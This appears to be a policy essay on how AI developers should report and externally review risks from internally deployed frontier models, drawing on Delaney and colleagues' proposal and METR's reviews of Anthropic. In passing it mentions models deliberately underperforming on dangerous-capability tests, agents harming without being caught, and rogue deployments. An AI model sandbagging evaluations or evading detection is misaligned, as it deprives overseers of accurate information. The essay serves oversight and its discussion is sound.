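Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. California and New York already ask large developers for regular summaries of such risks, but let the companies decide much of the content. Their guide describes what a good report would contain and when it is due.

The company first asks whether the new system is riskier than anything it has released, for example because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes its aims harder to check. If so, the company asks whether its previous safety argument still holds. That argument covers whether the model could do serious harm, whether it is inclined to, and whether it would get the chance. If any of these has got worse, the company has 14 days to send the regulator a new argument.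 Otherwise it reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

Suppose a lab has already reported on its best internal model. On 2 March it gives the model one extra tool, which needs no new report. On 10 March the lab gives its red team a version without safety filters. That version is riskier than anything the lab sells, so if the lab's earlier argument relied on the filters, a new argument is due by 24 March.

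The report should state how much model-written code goes into use without a person reading it, and whether models take part in decisions such as approving a training run. It should also cover the risk that the company's own staff steal or misuse a model, and give the strongest arguments against the company's conclusion. If the company leaves out one of the recommended kinds of evidence, it should explain why.

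Delaney and colleagues expect that, as models improve, the argument that a model is too weak to do harm will be the first safety argument to fail. METR's forecast about rogue deployments is consistent with this. A company that relies on that argument today will soon have to show that its model wouldn't try to do harm or would have no opportunity to, both of which are harder to show.

The proposal is too generous to developers in one respect: a company has to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. If a competitor recklessly releases a dangerous system, the standard falls for everybody. The company also still writes the report about itself. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reporting alone isn't enough and that its value depends on regulators who can assess the reports.

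### Outside review before staff use

A report that arrives two weeks after staff start using a model can't stop them from using it. Two weeks was a third of the time Mythos Preview spent inside Anthropic before its announcement. Anthropic did run a 24-hour review before giving Mythos Preview to staff, which included checking whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI now also reviews a model before staff can use it widely, but both companies are reviewing their own models.

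An outside evaluator couldn't do much in 24 hours, so the company could instead grant access in stages. After the company's own one-day review, a small group of staff could use the model with limited permissions while outsiders tested it for two or three weeks. The model would have no access to its successor's training code until the outsiders had reported. Dario Amodei has proposed a wait between models, which would leave plenty of time for this.

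Internal models change constantly, and many versions last only a few days. Requiring outside review of each one would halt research. It makes more sense to require review only for large jumps in ability and for versions with fewer safeguards, and to leave gradual changes to periodic assessments like METR's. If the company decides what counts as a large jump, it can avoid review by calling a new model a minor update. A trigger that outsiders can verify, such as the amount of computing used in training, would be safer.

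### Outsiders inside the company

Evaluators who already work inside a company can learn about a new model without waiting for an invitation. Two METR reviews of the same Anthropic risk report, published about two weeks apart, show how much working inside can add. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut it, but did neither. The METR team that spent eleven weeks at the company could compare the report with the data behind it, which led to the dispute over the threshold.

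METR wants developers to make such access routine. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that they share evidence on what has gone wrong with their models internally, and on whether training could be hiding signs of something worse. They would also share evidence on whether their agents could do serious harm without being caught, and on how much AI is speeding up their progress.

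METR would gain influence if companies accepted this, and it can't cover the whole industry. Its team at Anthropic had no power to stop anything and left at the end of October. Embedded evaluators can tell a board or a regulator that the company has misjudged a risk, but only if the agreement lets them speak to either directly.

### Secrecy and speed

Anthropic said its cuts to METR's report removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern even for someone who cares only about safety, because publishing methods that double the pace of research could speed up every developer. But the same reason could justify hiding almost anything embarrassing about internal deployment, and a reader can't tell whether it was used that way.

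The usual reply is to give different readers different amounts of detail. Delaney and colleagues would give regulators as complete a report as possible and let the company shorten the public summary. They would put details of defences against disloyal staff in a separate confidential annex, since a thief could use them. They also advise companies to consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read what they publish. Mowshowitz goes further and wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. A regulator who saw both versions could judge whether each cut protected a method or only the company's reputation.

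Companies can also publish their rules without revealing secrets, and the rules themselves give competitors very little help. METR's January 2025 article *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepted that openness can sometimes weaken security. It recommended that labs disclose how they decide on larger training runs and how they handle the risks of internal use, and that they protect whistleblowers who could report whether their company was following its own policies.

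The other objection is that reports and reviews take up the time of the people who understand the model best, so a company that waits for them may fall behind one that doesn't. Delaney and colleagues try to limit the burden by having companies report mainly on their riskiest internal system, reuse recent tests that are still valid, and write briefly when little has changed. A careful company would still be at a disadvantage if its rivals did nothing, which is the best argument for requiring the same reports from all of them. Faster research is also a reason to report more often. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as before, a report every three months covers as much progress as one every six months used to.
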